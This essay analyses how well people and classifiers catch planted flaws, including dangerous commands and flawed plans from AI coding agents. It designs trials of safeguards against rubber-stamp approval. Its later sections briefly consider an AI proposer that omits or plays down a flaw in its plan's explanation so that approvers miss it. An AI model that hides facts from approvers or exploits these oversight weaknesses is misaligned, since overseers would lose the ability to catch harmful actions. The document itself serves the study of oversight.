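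Deliberate caution explains only part of the effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) repeated the laboratory task but let people correct their last answer, and the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. Their volunteers had apparently got into the habit of pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. An "undo" button would help such people, but it would probably help less in mammography, where radiologists don't go through pictures that quickly. All of these studies concern searching pictures, and reading a contract or a plan may be different.

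Planting flaws only rarely makes the test slow. To estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs about 96 planted flaws. At one per 200 proposals, that means 19,200 proposals. An office that handles 50 a day would need about a year and a half, and the approver may have left by then.

Alternatively, an organisation can plant flaws often to make reviewers more vigilant. Gerald Weinberg recommended this for programmers in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1970). He took the idea from radar stations, which used artificial targets to keep operators alert through shifts when real aircraft almost never came. If the organisation always plants flaws, the catch rate it measures is also the real one, as long as real flaws resemble the planted ones. If it plants them for only a fortnight each year, the catch rate shows only how approvers behave during that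 fortnight.

If restoring an approver's vigilance makes her stricter without improving d′, her ability to tell flawed proposals from good ones, she will also reject more good proposals. An airport can tolerate searching a few more bags, but a court or hospital might find the delays worse than the flaws.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

An approver's behaviour can also depend on how rare she *believes* flaws to be, regardless of how rare they are. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026). The experiment does not measure people, but it separates how much the reviewer looks from how well it judges what it sees. Tests on people usually mix the two.

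The reviewer, a Claude model, received short briefs drafted by another Claude model, each giving nine figures from three companies' accounts. Lijo had replaced one figure with a wrong one in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time and needed nine lookups to check a whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error it let through as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

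In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs had a wrong figure, an error rate of 30%. When its instructions stated the true rate, the reviewer made lookups in every brief and caught all 12 errors. When they stated a rate of 3% for the same briefs, it made no lookups in 29 of them and missed 9 of the 12 errors.

Its judgement had not deteriorated. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Every miss came from a line it never opened. An auditor who saw only the 25% might have wrongly prescribed a better model or more training.

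Given the false 3%, the instructions also implied skipping the check, because the expected time lost to an error was then 18 minutes and a full check took 27. Lijo added a warning to treat the stated record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified but checked nothing, and 7 of the 12 errors got through.

A proposer with an undeserved reputation for accuracy could have the same effect on a human approver, though this experiment can't show whether it would. Lijo tested one model, whose instructions stated explicit costs, and he points out that the study isn't evidence about how people miss rare targets. The study also illustrates the difficulty of planting representative errors. With a limited number of lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of errors in which the planted figure belonged to another company in the same brief, so that the number appeared twice.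 It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

### When reviewers recognise the test

In the *BMJ* trial, Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study. Some reviewers searched for the topic, found the original article and realised that someone had corrupted the paper, so they looked harder for errors. Others found the original and assumed that the paper must be good because a journal had already published it. Nobody knows how much either reaction changed the reviews.

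People also have a motive to recognise tests when jobs or contracts depend on the results. Government inspectors found that, from August 2003 to May 2004, staff at San Francisco's airport had followed undercover testers on security cameras and warned the screeners. The scores therefore measured how well the staff could spot testers.

Suppose an approver recognises a fraction k of planted proposals and always rejects those. Her measured catch rate is

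k + (1 − k)c

If an approver catches 20% of real flaws but also recognises a quarter of the planted proposals and rejects them, she appears to catch 40%. Planting sound proposals as controls can reveal this, provided the tester makes them in the same way as the flawed ones. If she is reacting to something artificial about the file, such as an unfamiliar supplier or an odd date format, she will reject many of the controls too. If she rejects 2% of ordinary good proposals, she would reject about 26% of the controls. This check fails if some other clue lets her tell planted flaws from controls, so testers should also ask approvers afterwards which proposals they suspected.

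A seeded-error test can also work when reviewers know about it, as long as they can't tell seeded errors from real ones. Airport screeners all know that fictional threats appear on their screens, but they can't tell a fictional gun from a real one, so they can't do well on the test while neglecting the job.

### Consent and harm

A covert test deceives the people it measures, uses their time, and risks letting a bad proposal through. A test that Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota ran in August 2020 had all three problems. They wanted to know whether someone could slip harmful changes into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They used invented names to email deliberately flawed patches (small proposed changes to the code) to the maintainers who decide what to include. They said they had planned to reveal the flaw as soon as a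 maintainer approved a patch, before it could enter the code.

Wu and Lu had not asked anyone at the Linux project for permission, and their university's ethics board decided only afterwards that the study did not count as research on human subjects. In April 2021, after more questionable patches arrived from the same research group, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned contributions from the university. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Developers then re-examined more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions, most of which were sound.

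The test was not very informative either. An advisory board of the Linux Foundation identified five patches. One was meant to be harmful but was sound because the researchers had misunderstood the code, and a maintainer rightly accepted it. Maintainers rejected or ignored the other four. An ignored patch doesn't show that a reviewer noticed the flaw, and so few patches can't give a useful catch rate.

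The researchers explained in their apology that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. Asking permission does create problems. In the *BMJ* trial, only 48% of the eligible reviewers agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the remaining reviewers were better than average.

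But there are options between full warning and none. The head of a project can agree to a test, set its limits and appoint someone to stop planted proposals from taking effect, without telling the reviewers when it will happen. An employer can tell approvers when they join that some proposals will be tests. Either would have met most of the objections to the Minnesota study. Wu and Lu could also have submitted their patches to paid volunteers working on a copy of the code, though these volunteers might have read them differently than the project's own reviewers.

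The case for secrecy is stronger when the approver has power over other people's safety and might hide its failings. The GAO did not ask the ethics boards for consent, and a warning would have ruined the test. Coast IRB discovered the deception shortly before the congressional hearing. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the board called the submission a fraud that broke federal and state law, and reported it. The complaint has some merit, since the investigators had forged a medical licence. But the alternative was to let a real company discover the same weakness, with real patients. The GAO also answered to Congress and did not intend to operate on anyone. When a real company sent a study to the GAO's fake board, the investigators declined the work and destroyed the documents.

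Somebody other than the tester should hold a list of the planted proposals, so that they can still be removed if the tester falls ill or forgets. Where possible, approving a planted proposal should have no real effect, as in the airport test, where the gun is only a picture. Likewise, when testing people who approve an AI coding agent's commands, a tester can plant a dangerous command in a copy of the system that contains nothing of value.

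Approvers will also want to know what happens if they fail. If the organisation uses a few planted flaws to decide whom to dismiss, many of the decisions will depend on luck. An approver who catches 70% of flaws has about a 16% chance of missing at least three out of five. The threat of dismissal would also give approvers a strong reason to warn each other about tests, as the staff in San Francisco did.

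## Human approval of AI agents' actions and plans

A coding agent can ask for permission one command at a time or for a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most commands and shows the user a prompt. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt gives the command "npm test", the description "Run the test suite" and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer

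- yes,
- yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form,
- yes, and switch to auto mode, or
- no.

The agent stops if the user answers only "no". If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues the task. For shell commands, the second answer also covers later sessions in the same project, so with one click the user approves commands that nobody has written yet.

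Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists only one way to say no when the agent presents a whole plan. The user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor and approve the new version.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a plan leaves out details, so its approver can't catch an error in a single low-level command. Someone who sees every command may still miss the one that matters among hundreds. The prompt may not help much either, because most prompts in working products show only the raw command, which technical users can judge but others usually can't, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases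 the user was letting actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

### Approval rates for single commands

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic took the higher figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but also said that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

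If most prompts are safe, a careful user would approve most of them too. Users reject 3% of prompts, so if 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous, they could be catching every dangerous one. If 10 in 100 are dangerous, they catch at most 30% of them.

The rejection rate more than halved as approvals rose from 93% to 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Users' settings also affect which prompts they see. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Rules that allow routine commands make unusual ones a larger share of the remaining prompts, which should lower the approval rate. But if the users who refused most often had moved to auto mode, the approval rate among the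 rest would have risen.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test, which is much better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a "clearly dangerous" command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode. The announcement gives no examples of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

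| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. With this many testers, chance alone would move the human figure only between about 12% and 16%. Anthropic published the counts 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the other counts are calculated from these by subtraction.

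The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

Any refusal counted as a "catch", whatever the tester's reason, so the false-rejection rate is important. Testers answered ordinary prompts throughout their sessions, and those could have served as sound controls, but Anthropic did not publish how often testers refused them. Without that rate, nobody can calculate d′, which measures how well the testers told dangerous commands from safe ones.

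| If testers refused this share of safe commands | d′ would be about |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 0.3% | 1.6 |

The testers in the first row refuse at random. The second row uses the rejection rate of Claude Code's ordinary users, who may behave differently from paid testers. The third describes people who seldom refuse anything but have a fair idea of which commands are dangerous. They might catch many more dangerous commands if they were more willing to refuse, whereas the testers in the first row would only refuse more safe and dangerous commands alike.

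Anthropic did publish both rates for the classifier in March. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, which Anthropic counts as false alarms, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. These rates give a d′ of about 3.6, but with only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Users should judge this better than the classifier, because they know what they meant. The planted test gives them little chance to apply that knowledge, because its commands look dangerous in any task, so it may understate what a person can contribute.

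The setting could have biased the result in either direction. People may read more carefully than usual when they know they are being evaluated, but less carefully in a test environment where they have no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making its own classifier the default.

Its figures from real sessions agree with the test but are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also choose their mode, and if they keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm even if they review actions well.

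### Attention over a long session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. The testers probably stopped reading, and the interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support this explanation. Software practitioners said they had become less careful over the months. They clicked past prompts they recognised and, under pressure to deliver, approved some without reviewing them.

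The fall doesn't show whether the testers' judgement got worse or they only became less willing to refuse, as people do when targets are rare. If early testers refused 3% of safe commands and late ones refused 0.5%, sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.9 for both groups. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts in a row has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who reaches 50 prompts in a session may click quickly in general, and may have been just as careless at the start. Randomizing the planted command's position would not fully solve this problem if some testers never reached the later positions.

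Planting several commands for each tester would show whether the same person's attention falls, but it would make the overall catch rate less certain. Two decisions by one person tend to resemble each other, so the second adds less information than a decision by somebody new. With m decisions per person and a correlation ρ between them, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

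If the vendor had hired 105 testers and planted ten commands for each, and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 3.7. The margin of error on the 13.6% would grow from about 2 percentage points to about 4, even though the number of planted commands would be almost the same.

Outside the laboratory, users of Claude Code also grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The added autonomy could come from fatigue or from sensible trust in an agent that has done well so far, and the two look the same in a log of approvals.

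### Checking without catching

People also miss flaws while they are actively checking, so boredom is only part of the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and in two tasks the code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. One program, for example, ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

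Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. To find the billing error, they had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

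Participants seldom realised they had missed anything. After 34 of 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that asks approvers whether they are sure, or logs whether they opened the file and ran a test, would learn little about how often they catch defects. Time was more informative, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it.

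Seeing the agent fail seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so a couple of weak programmers could account for much of the difference, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

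Another set of experiments found that people who read a long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). These experiments used artificial tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in their actual work.

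### When people know that an AI made the mistake

An approver can also see a mistake and leave it alone. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether this is more likely when the mistake comes from an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

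The teachers saw a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. In one version, four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less fully if they believed it came from an AI. Their own marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair one when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%.

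When the mark was too generous, there was no clear difference, but this result is imprecise. It is consistent with an AI label widening the gap by 0.4 points or narrowing it by 0.6.

The list made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment tested teachers' willingness to overrule a grader more than their ability to spot an error. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, it tested reactivity more than receptivity. The label was not the main problem, because even when teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake, they left the harsh mark well over a point from the fair one on average.

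Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because harshness made it seem competent. But they asked teachers about competence only after the marking, so a teacher who had let the 5 stand may have rated the grader more highly to justify that decision. Someone approving an agent's plan always knows that an AI wrote it, but applying the 22% from school marks to plans would be a guess.

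### Why users send plans back

Plan approval has become more important as classifiers have taken over reviewing individual commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and began extending it to most of its other Claude apps in October.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, thirteen times the rate for single commands. Anthropic offers this as evidence that users scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, and people who turn on plan mode have usually chosen to review something. But a high rejection rate shows only that users are responding to something in the plans. It doesn't show that they catch the most important problems, because a user who would like an extra test and a user who has noticed that the plan would delete customer records both press "No, keep planning". The same limitation applies to counting the surveillance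 court's changes to draft applications.

The 39% is also a share of plans, not tasks. For every 100 plans that users approve, they reject about 64. Those rejections could come from 64 tasks with one rejection each, or from 10 tasks with six or seven each, while users approved the first plan in the other 90.

*Waypoint* (2026) looked more closely at what people ask for when they review plans. Participants reviewed plans in a coding agent's ordinary plan mode and in Waypoint, an interface for commenting on and editing plans. The researchers sorted 137 interventions by type. Some participants asked for more detail, and 19 interventions concerned only the plan's presentation. Few interventions were outright rejections.

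Participants also made more interventions with Waypoint (83) than with plan mode (54). They asked for 21 rounds of revision with each interface, so a count of returned plans would not have shown this difference. Review and revision, including the time the agent spent rewriting, took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 with plan mode.

Several kinds of data would help to separate requests for changes from the detection of harm:

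- Users' comments, sorted by whether they mention a danger, a mistake or a preference. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) has a scheme that sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections, interruptions and changes of direction. It would need a further label for harm, since a user can reject a plan for any reason.
- The plans before and after revision. A reader who doesn't know which came first could judge whether the revision removed something harmful.
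- A second reading of approved plans, to find harmful ones that users let through.
- Users' answers to planted harmful plans and to sound controls.

Comments and revisions could show how many rejections had stopped something harmful, but not the catch rate.

### Flawed plans that looked sound

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to testing people on plans with planted flaws. The researchers asked 248 people to use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The assistant, which ran on the now old GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task. The researchers chose the tasks so that three plans were sound and three had flaws. Participants then said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

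About half of the participants (127 people) could not edit the plans, so they all judged the same ones. They distrusted both the flawed plans and the sound plans about 13% of the time. If distrust counts as rejection, the catch rate equals the false-rejection rate, so d′ is 0.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. One of the "flawed" plans, for the credit card, still led to a correct result in more than 70% of automatic and supervised runs, so trusting it was reasonable. One of the sound plans, for a trip to Japan, usually ended badly because the assistant carried it out wrongly. A fairer comparison uses the plans with clear results. The plan for two currency transactions put both into one step, which made the assistant skip one, and the plan never succeeded without editing. The alarm and flight plans succeeded at least 89% of the time. Participants distrusted the currency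 plan about 16% of the time and the other two about 10% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.3.

Participants were at best slightly able to tell good plans from bad ones. Each person judged all six plans, and someone who trusts one is likely to trust the rest, so the estimate is less certain than if each answer had come from a different person. Participants also gave an opinion instead of permission, and they might have taken more care if saying yes had moved their own money.

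The other participants could edit the plans before the assistant carried them out. This helped with the currency task, where the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, but editing made all three sound plans worse on average. For the alarm, automatic runs succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% when people could change it. He and colleagues conclude that involving users in planning can do harm when the plan is already good. Some plans that Claude Code's users send back may likewise be worse after revision, and the 39% would include those rejections too.

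## Testing whether a safeguard on AI plan approval works

If approvers miss most bad plans, their organisation can add a step before approval. In "considering the opposite", the approver writes down reasons why the decision they are leaning towards might be wrong. In a pre-mortem, the approver assumes that the plan went ahead and failed, and explains why. In devil's advocacy, the approver hears a person or an AI argue against the plan, whether or not it is bad, before deciding.

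Any of these safeguards might help approvers notice flaws, or might only make them suspicious of every plan. The test is therefore whether the safeguard makes approvers reject more bad plans without rejecting more good ones.

An organisation can't tell whether a safeguard works by introducing it and watching the approval rate, partly because the plans may change at the same time. In *SIMMER* (2026), prompting an AI planner to check for future problems before writing a plan cut failures by an average of 1.48 per plan, and irreversible failures by 0.18 from a baseline of 0.55. If a company introduced this prompt for its AI and a pre-mortem for its approvers in the same month, fewer bad plans would get through, but nobody could tell how much the approvers had contributed.

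### How to run the trial

1. Write matched pairs of plans that differ in one consequential fact. For example, an AI agent proposes to copy a company's customer records to a new database and then erase the old one. In the good version, it copies every record. In the bad version, it copies only the last two years, so the older records are lost.
2. Ask experts to confirm that the good version is good and the bad one is bad. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built similar material from problems in fields such as medicine, mathematics and coding. For some of it, they had AI models insert errors, and experts then checked and sometimes rewrote the results.
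3. Keep bad plans rare. With 50 pairs, each approver could see one version from each pair, 48 good and 2 bad. Twenty-five different lists would let every plan appear in its bad version on exactly one list. The organisers can then compare each bad plan with its own good version, so a badly written plan doesn't distort the result.
4. Assign approvers at random to three groups. One reviews as usual and one uses the safeguard. The third gets the same extra minutes without the safeguard, because more time might help by itself.
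5. Have someone who doesn't know which group the approver was in judge whether the reason for each rejection names the planted flaw. Recchia and colleagues note that most research on overseeing AI scores only the verdict.
6. Fix the outcomes in advance. The organisers could declare that the safeguard works only if the catch rate clearly rises and they can rule out a rise of more than 3 percentage points in false rejections.

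Repeating the trial with the same approvers some weeks later would also be worthwhile, because people can learn to click through a safeguard too. In interviews for *Waypoint*, six of ten software practitioners said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". An approver could similarly write "the code might have a bug" in every pre-mortem.

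### More refusal or better judgement

Suppose approvers without a safeguard catch 30% of bad plans and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. The organisation tries two safeguards, and each raises the catch rate to 50%. The last two rows assume 1,000 plans, 40 of which are bad.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| False-rejection rate | 5% | 14% | 5% |
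| Discrimination (d′) | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| Criterion | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Bad plans stopped | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Good plans rejected | 48 | 134 | 48 |

Safeguard A has only made approvers more willing to reject plans. If the organisation had told them to be stricter until they caught half the bad plans, they would have rejected about 13% of the good ones, slightly fewer than with A. Safeguard B has improved approvers' judgement, because they catch more bad plans without rejecting more good ones. The two safeguards would look equally effective in a trial that counted only the bad plans caught.

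Safeguard A stops 8 more bad plans but also 86 more good ones, so it could still be worth using if a bad plan does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. In that case, though, telling approvers to be stricter would achieve the same result with less work.

### How many approvers

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

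n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

decisions about bad plans. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Each approver makes two such decisions. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the requirement grows by a factor of 1.3 to 117 decisions, or 59 approvers in each group.

It takes more people to show that false rejections have not risen. No trial can prove that the rise is exactly zero, which is why the organisers set a limit of 3 points. If the true rate is 5% in both groups, an 80% chance of ruling out a larger rise requires about

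n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.03² ≈ 650

decisions about good plans in each group. The 1.64 replaces 1.96 because only a rise matters here. Each approver makes 48 of these decisions, so even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the requirement by 5.7, to about 3,700 decisions or 78 approvers.

A hundred approvers in each group, four for each list, would meet both requirements and allow for some dropouts. This would also give the trial a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ from 1.12 to 1.64. At five minutes a plan, each person would work for a little over four hours. The three groups together would review 15,000 plans, which is expensive but feasible for a large company.

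### When the AI also writes the explanation

An AI agent usually writes both the plan and the reasons for it. It may leave out a fact because it didn't notice it, because it thought the fact unimportant, or because the fact would have led to a refusal. The approver reads the same text in each case. A practitioner in *Waypoint* described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. A second practitioner said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head".

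The trial can vary how much the explanation reveals. In the database example, the explanation could state outright that the agent will copy only two years of records and permanently erase the rest. It could play down the flaw with wording such as "copies records within the standard two-year window". Or it could omit the flaw and mention only that the agent copies the records, leaving the two-year limit in a settings file that the approver can open.

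In a fourth version, the limit appears nowhere the approver can look. The good and bad files are identical, so no safeguard can improve d′. If approvers who do a pre-mortem reject 15% of these files and other approvers reject 5%, the 10-point difference directly measures how much suspicion the pre-mortem added.

The wording needs the same care. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment, planned for 400 people judging one AI debate each, that tested whether jargon, long-windedness, fallacies or a misleading starting point would sway judges towards one side. Only five judges were planned for each altered debate, so the test would cover many texts and a single odd one couldn't decide the result. A plan trial could similarly add jargon to some explanations, in both the good and bad versions.

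Showing approvers more of the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried displays that focused on an agent's steps and found that the steps gave people useful context, but that people could also use them to justify relying on the agent too much.

### Who supplies the objections

A devil's advocate can be the AI that proposed the plan, another AI or a person. The proposing AI may know the most, since it has inspected the files, but it may overlook the same flaw twice or have a reason not to mention it. Ghanem proposes a way to measure shared blind spots:

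ratio = miss rate on the proposer's own flaws / miss rate on flaws planted independently

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 60% of the flaws that the proposing AI makes and 30% of those that people planted. The reviewer is twice as likely to miss a flaw when the proposer made it, which gives a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer and proposer fail independently. The two sets of flaws need to be similar in kind and difficulty, or the ratio will partly reflect differences between them.

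The table lists comparisons that would separate the possible effects.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Flaw stated or played down | How much approvers depend on the wording |
| Flaw played down or left in a settings file | Whether approvers look beyond the explanation |
| Flaw hidden completely, with or without the safeguard | Added suspicion |
| Objections from the proposing AI or from a fresh copy of the same model | The effect of having written the plan |
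| Objections from a fresh copy or from a different AI model | Blind spots that copies of one model share |
| Objections from another AI or from a person, in the same format and without names | What the person knows or notices that the AI doesn't |
| The same objections, labelled as an AI's or a person's | The effect of the label |

An organisation doesn't need to run all of these conditions at once. A safeguard might add 20 points when the flaw is stated and nothing when it is omitted, but detecting that difference would take roughly four times as many approvers in total as one simple comparison. If money is short, I expect the omitted flaw to be the most valuable condition to keep, because that is where a proposer's control over the explanation matters most.

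Some evidence suggests that hearing two AIs argue opposite sides helps people judge correctly more than hearing one persuasive AI does. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. The share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AIs. When a single AI argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy did not clearly change (51.25% before, 48.75% after). The debate group started about 10 points lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

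AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A safeguard that works on people may not work on an AI that reviews plans in their place.

How the approver asks for objections matters too. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on various decisions, and some then discussed them with an ordinary AI chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. An approver who says "this looks fine to me, any concerns?" may therefore hear very few objections. It seems safer to ask for them before stating an opinion.

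*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that dissent is most effective when the dissenter believes it, and that people who play devil's advocate may worry about being accepted by the group. A trial could therefore compare people told to object to a plan with people who think the plan is bad.

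### Trials of prompts that force reflection

Older experiments gave some grounds for hope. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the design forced them to think, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's answer. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues showed AI-written criticisms of summaries to people, who found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. But a safeguard must also leave people willing to approve good work, and criticisms can turn them against it.

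Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, ran an experiment closer to the trial described here. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Two plans were sound, and three contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

In response to a "WhatIf" prompt, one group picked the most critical step in the plan and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. This resembles a pre-mortem, except that they did not have to assume the whole plan had failed. An "Assumptions" group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

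The WhatIf group accepted flawed work most often and the Assumptions group least often. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but neither group differed clearly from the people who had no prompt. False rejections didn't clearly differ between any of the groups. The experiment therefore favours the Assumptions prompt over the WhatIf prompt but doesn't show that either improves on ordinary review. Even this ranking is a little doubtful, because the paper's adjusted analysis reverses it, with 33% accuracy for Assumptions and 58% for WhatIf. The paper nevertheless treats the two analyses as consistent.

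The Assumptions and WhatIf prompts also differed in both what they asked and how their questions were produced. GPT-4o, the AI model that had written the plans, also wrote the Assumptions questions for each step and included possible answers. The WhatIf questions came from a fixed template. If the Assumptions prompt did help, the reason could be that looking for assumptions is a good exercise or that the AI supplied useful hints. Giving both groups a fixed template would separate these explanations.

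In interviews, one participant who was looking for assumptions noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material, which is the kind of observation needed to catch an omitted fact. Several people treated the WhatIf prompt as a request to double-check the plan's logic, and few traced what would follow if a step failed. A real pre-mortem might work better because participants are told that the plan has failed and only have to explain why, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

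Judging the exercises by how often people changed their ratings, or by how helpful people found them, would have misled the researchers. The Assumptions group changed their ratings of the AI's work more often than the group without a prompt, but did not clearly catch more errors. People rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination had no clear effect on missed errors.

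### Trials of AI devil's advocates

Chiang and colleagues tested four AI devil's advocates on 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and a second AI system gave them predictions that were often wrong. The advocates argued against either this AI's prediction or the group's majority view. Some only raised questions at the start, while others replied throughout the discussion.

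Only the advocate that argued against the AI and kept replying raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount, 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). This evidence is thin because, if none of the four advocates had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be up to about 19%. The researchers also did not find that advocates changed how groups responded to wrong AI predictions. That case matters most for plan approval because it corresponds to the catch rate.

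Groups with the most successful advocate were the most accurate but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A manager who relied on a satisfaction survey would have dropped the only version that seemed to work.

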